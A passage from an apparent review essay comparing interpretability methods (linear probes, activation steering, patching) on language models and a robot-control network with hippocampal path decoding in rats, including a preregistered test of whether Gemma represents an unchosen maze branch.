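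Jung and colleagues then tried steering the models by adding a multiple of a probe's direction to the activations during writing. In OLMo, steering towards changes between characters raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and steering away from them lowered it by 24. In Gemma, steering in either direction lowered the share and often made the text degenerate, even though the probes had predicted the next event slightly better in Gemma than in OLMo.

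The successful steering of OLMo is also weak evidence that the model normally uses this direction. Steering worked both ways only when the added amount was at least 16 times the standard deviation of the activations along the direction. Activations would almost never reach such values while the model was generating text normally.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, found a similar gap in π0.5, a network that controls a robot arm using camera images and written instructions. From the activations at layer 0, a linear probe could estimate how much of a task remained, accounting for 95% of the variance. To change the probe's estimate from y to y*, they added

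((y* − y) / ‖w‖²) w

to the activations. This makes the probe's output exactly y*. If the network used the signal, the arm should have behaved as though it were further along in the task, but it did not.

The network may still use information about its progress despite this result. When Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a separate probe at each later layer, those probes gave the same estimates as before, so the change had no visible effect on the progress signal beyond layer 0. The later layers may compute progress from other information in the images. If so, the experiment altered a copy of the signal that the network did not use, like h₂ in the two-number example, and did not test the other copies.

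The probe's label was also misleading. When the instruction changed from moving a pear to moving an apple, but the images still showed the robot arm moving the pear, the probe's estimate of progress barely changed. The probe apparently estimated how far along the scene looked rather than the robot's progress on its assigned task. Similarly, a decoder confined to a track can output a path into one of the track's arms when the cells represent somewhere beside that arm. Bhardwaj and colleagues could make a probe respond to the instruction by retraining it with mismatched examples, but it then accounted for only 33% of the variance in normal runs.

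### The path a language model does not choose

In the preprint *Before the Choice*, Sion starts from Johnson and Redish's recordings of hippocampal sweeps and asks whether a language model that is about to choose one path has activations that contain the path it is about to reject. Sion separates three properties: the model may have content about a possible future, it may run a computation that constructs that future, and the content may guide its choice. Evidence for one does not establish the others. For instance, a model could have stored the layout of a maze without tracing a route through it before each choice.

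Sion tested content in Gemma-4-31B, one of the models Jung and colleagues had used. Each prompt described a small maze as a set of rules for moving between states with arbitrary names. Two branches led to different rewards, and the model answered "A" or "B" to choose one. Sion recorded the model's activations just before the answer and trained a probe to identify which of six candidates was the second state along the branch the model did not choose.

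In an early version of the test, the target was the last state on the unchosen branch. That state always had the lowest reward in the prompt, so a program could have found it by looking for the smallest number, without following any path. Sion therefore changed the target.

The mazes came in pairs that differed in the unchosen branch but had the same best choice. The probe got credit for a pair only if it was right for both mazes, so independent random guesses would score 1/36, or about 0.028. Sion preregistered the main test, fixing the probe and the criteria for success before examining the test data. On 293 pairs, the probe scored 0.020. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, but no activations, scored 0.195.

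This failure is weak evidence about what the model represents, because the probe also failed to read much simpler information. It compared the activations with a fixed representation of each candidate's name. In follow-up tests, it could not reliably identify even states that the prompt had named explicitly, such as the first state on the chosen branch. Other linear probes could read the model's choice from the activations with 97% to 100% accuracy. The information Sion was looking for could therefore have been present in a form this probe could not detect.

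Sion then used a better representation of the candidates, taken from the model's activations as it processed their names in the prompt. This raised the paired score to about 0.69, but the result was hard to interpret because only two states lay at the relevant distance, one on each branch, so identifying the chosen state was enough to work out the other. A program that used this process of elimination scored 0.82, higher than the probe. A T-maze has the same problem, since a decoder that predicts a rat will go left also identifies the arm it will reject.

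In a redesigned test, the unchosen branch split into two chains, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. The two mazes in each pair swapped these chains but kept the choice the same. Sion put the candidates' names before the rules that differed in the prompts, which made the model's representations of the candidates identical in both mazes. A program given only the choice and these representations would have to give the same answer for both mazes, so it would be right for one and wrong for the other, an accuracy of 0.5.

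The probe could do better than 0.5 only by using the activations just before the answer, and its accuracy was 0.521, not significantly above 0.5 (p = 0.18, from 141 families of related mazes). This time the method had passed tests on the chosen branch, identifying its first state from 12 candidates with 89% accuracy and which way it continued with 76% accuracy.

The second result is stronger evidence than the first, but it does not show that the model lacked information about the unchosen branch. The 95% interval runs from 0.480 to 0.557, so a small effect is possible. The probe also covered only one position in the text and one layer, which Sion had selected for its performance on the chosen branch. Information about the unchosen branch could have been elsewhere, or in a form that this type of probe could not read.

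When the differing rules came before the candidates' names, accuracy rose to 0.703. Some information about the unchosen branch was therefore readable in that setup, although the mazes and available information differed too much for a direct comparison. The redesigned test was also exploratory, and Sion decided against a confirmatory test with 600 new families because that test would have had roughly a 35% chance of detecting the effect if the true accuracy was only about 0.52.

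Even if Sion had been able to read the rewarded chain from the activations, this would not have shown that the model simulated the path forwards, because the model could have found the chain by working backwards from the rewards. Sion also planned to alter the activations to see whether the choice changed, but never ran this test, so the study provides no evidence about whether the unchosen path guides the model's choice.

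### Comparing networks with brains

Information that can be decoded from a network or a brain may go unused, and a better decoder cannot show whether it is used. A failed probe also does not prove that the information is absent. Similarly, if theta sweeps fail to predict a rat's turn, its hippocampus may still contain information about the turn.

Researchers can record a network much more completely than a rat, in which many possible common causes go unrecorded. They have the network's entire input and all its weights, and can recover every activation, so no common cause can go unrecorded, although they may still fail to recognise one. They also have to choose which activations to examine. Sion saved about 333,000 numbers for each prompt, all from a single position in the text.

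Researchers can also give a network the same input twice. Sion repeated 20 runs and got identical activations down to the last bit. If patching changes an answer in such a network, the patch must have caused the change, so a researcher can measure its effect on a single image or prompt. A rat never faces the same trial twice, because it remembers the first one and its attention and hunger change. Neuroscientists therefore have to randomise an intervention over many trials and compare averages. If forcing a left-arm path raised left turns from 50% to 65%, they would need about 170 trials with the intervention and 170 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance threshold.

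A rat's variability is useful, though, because researchers can compare trials with the same goal but different decoded paths. They can't do this with a network that gives identical activations for identical inputs. To vary its activations without intervening on them directly, they have to change the prompt, and that change might itself explain any difference in the answer.

Language models can choose their words with some randomness, but this does not solve the problem for a one-word answer, because the model computes its activations before the random draw. In a longer text, each randomly chosen word becomes part of the input for the next, so both the activations and the text differ between runs. This is why Jung and colleagues needed predictors that used only the text. Neuroscientists can make more use of natural variation, although it has hidden causes of its own.

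Researchers can intervene much more precisely in networks than in brains. They can change activations along one direction at one layer and leave everything else at that layer unchanged, whereas in Robinson and colleagues' mice, light aimed at chosen place cells also affected others. But a numerically precise change to activations may not precisely change what they represent. The features that Tiwari and colleagues removed from the truth probe turned out to push the model towards one answer, and the progress signal that Bhardwaj and colleagues added had no visible effect on later layers.

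Like stimulating place cells, intervening in a network can create a state that would not normally occur. When Huang and Chang copied a token from an image with four shapes into a run on an image with one, they produced a combination that no single image would have caused. With the strongest steering towards changes between characters, 7 of OLMo's 100 stories contained no identifiable events. However, researchers can measure how far they have moved a network from its usual activations and compare the effect with that of a random direction. In a rat, they can make such checks only on the cells they record.

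The analogy is weaker for checking a decoder's answers. Sion could calculate the correct state on the unchosen branch from the rules of the maze and so measure how often the probe was right. Researchers can compare a moving rat's decoded position with its real one. But when the rat stands at a junction and its place cells fire in a sequence that decodes as the left arm, researchers have no independent record of what the sequence represents. Comparing the decoded path with shuffled data or with the rat's next turn does not give an error rate.

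Layers are successive steps in one calculation, so they also do not correspond to moments in a rat's pause, and a signal that changes from layer to layer is not a sweep along a path. A sequence of words is a closer match, because the model runs another round of computation for each new word and can draw on earlier activations. Information that does not affect the next word may still affect a later one, much as a replay might affect a later turn.

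Replay may also strengthen a rat's memory without affecting its next turn. The models in these experiments had fixed weights during testing, so their activations could not have had a similar lasting effect. If a signal in such a model has no effect on any later output, the model has not used it.
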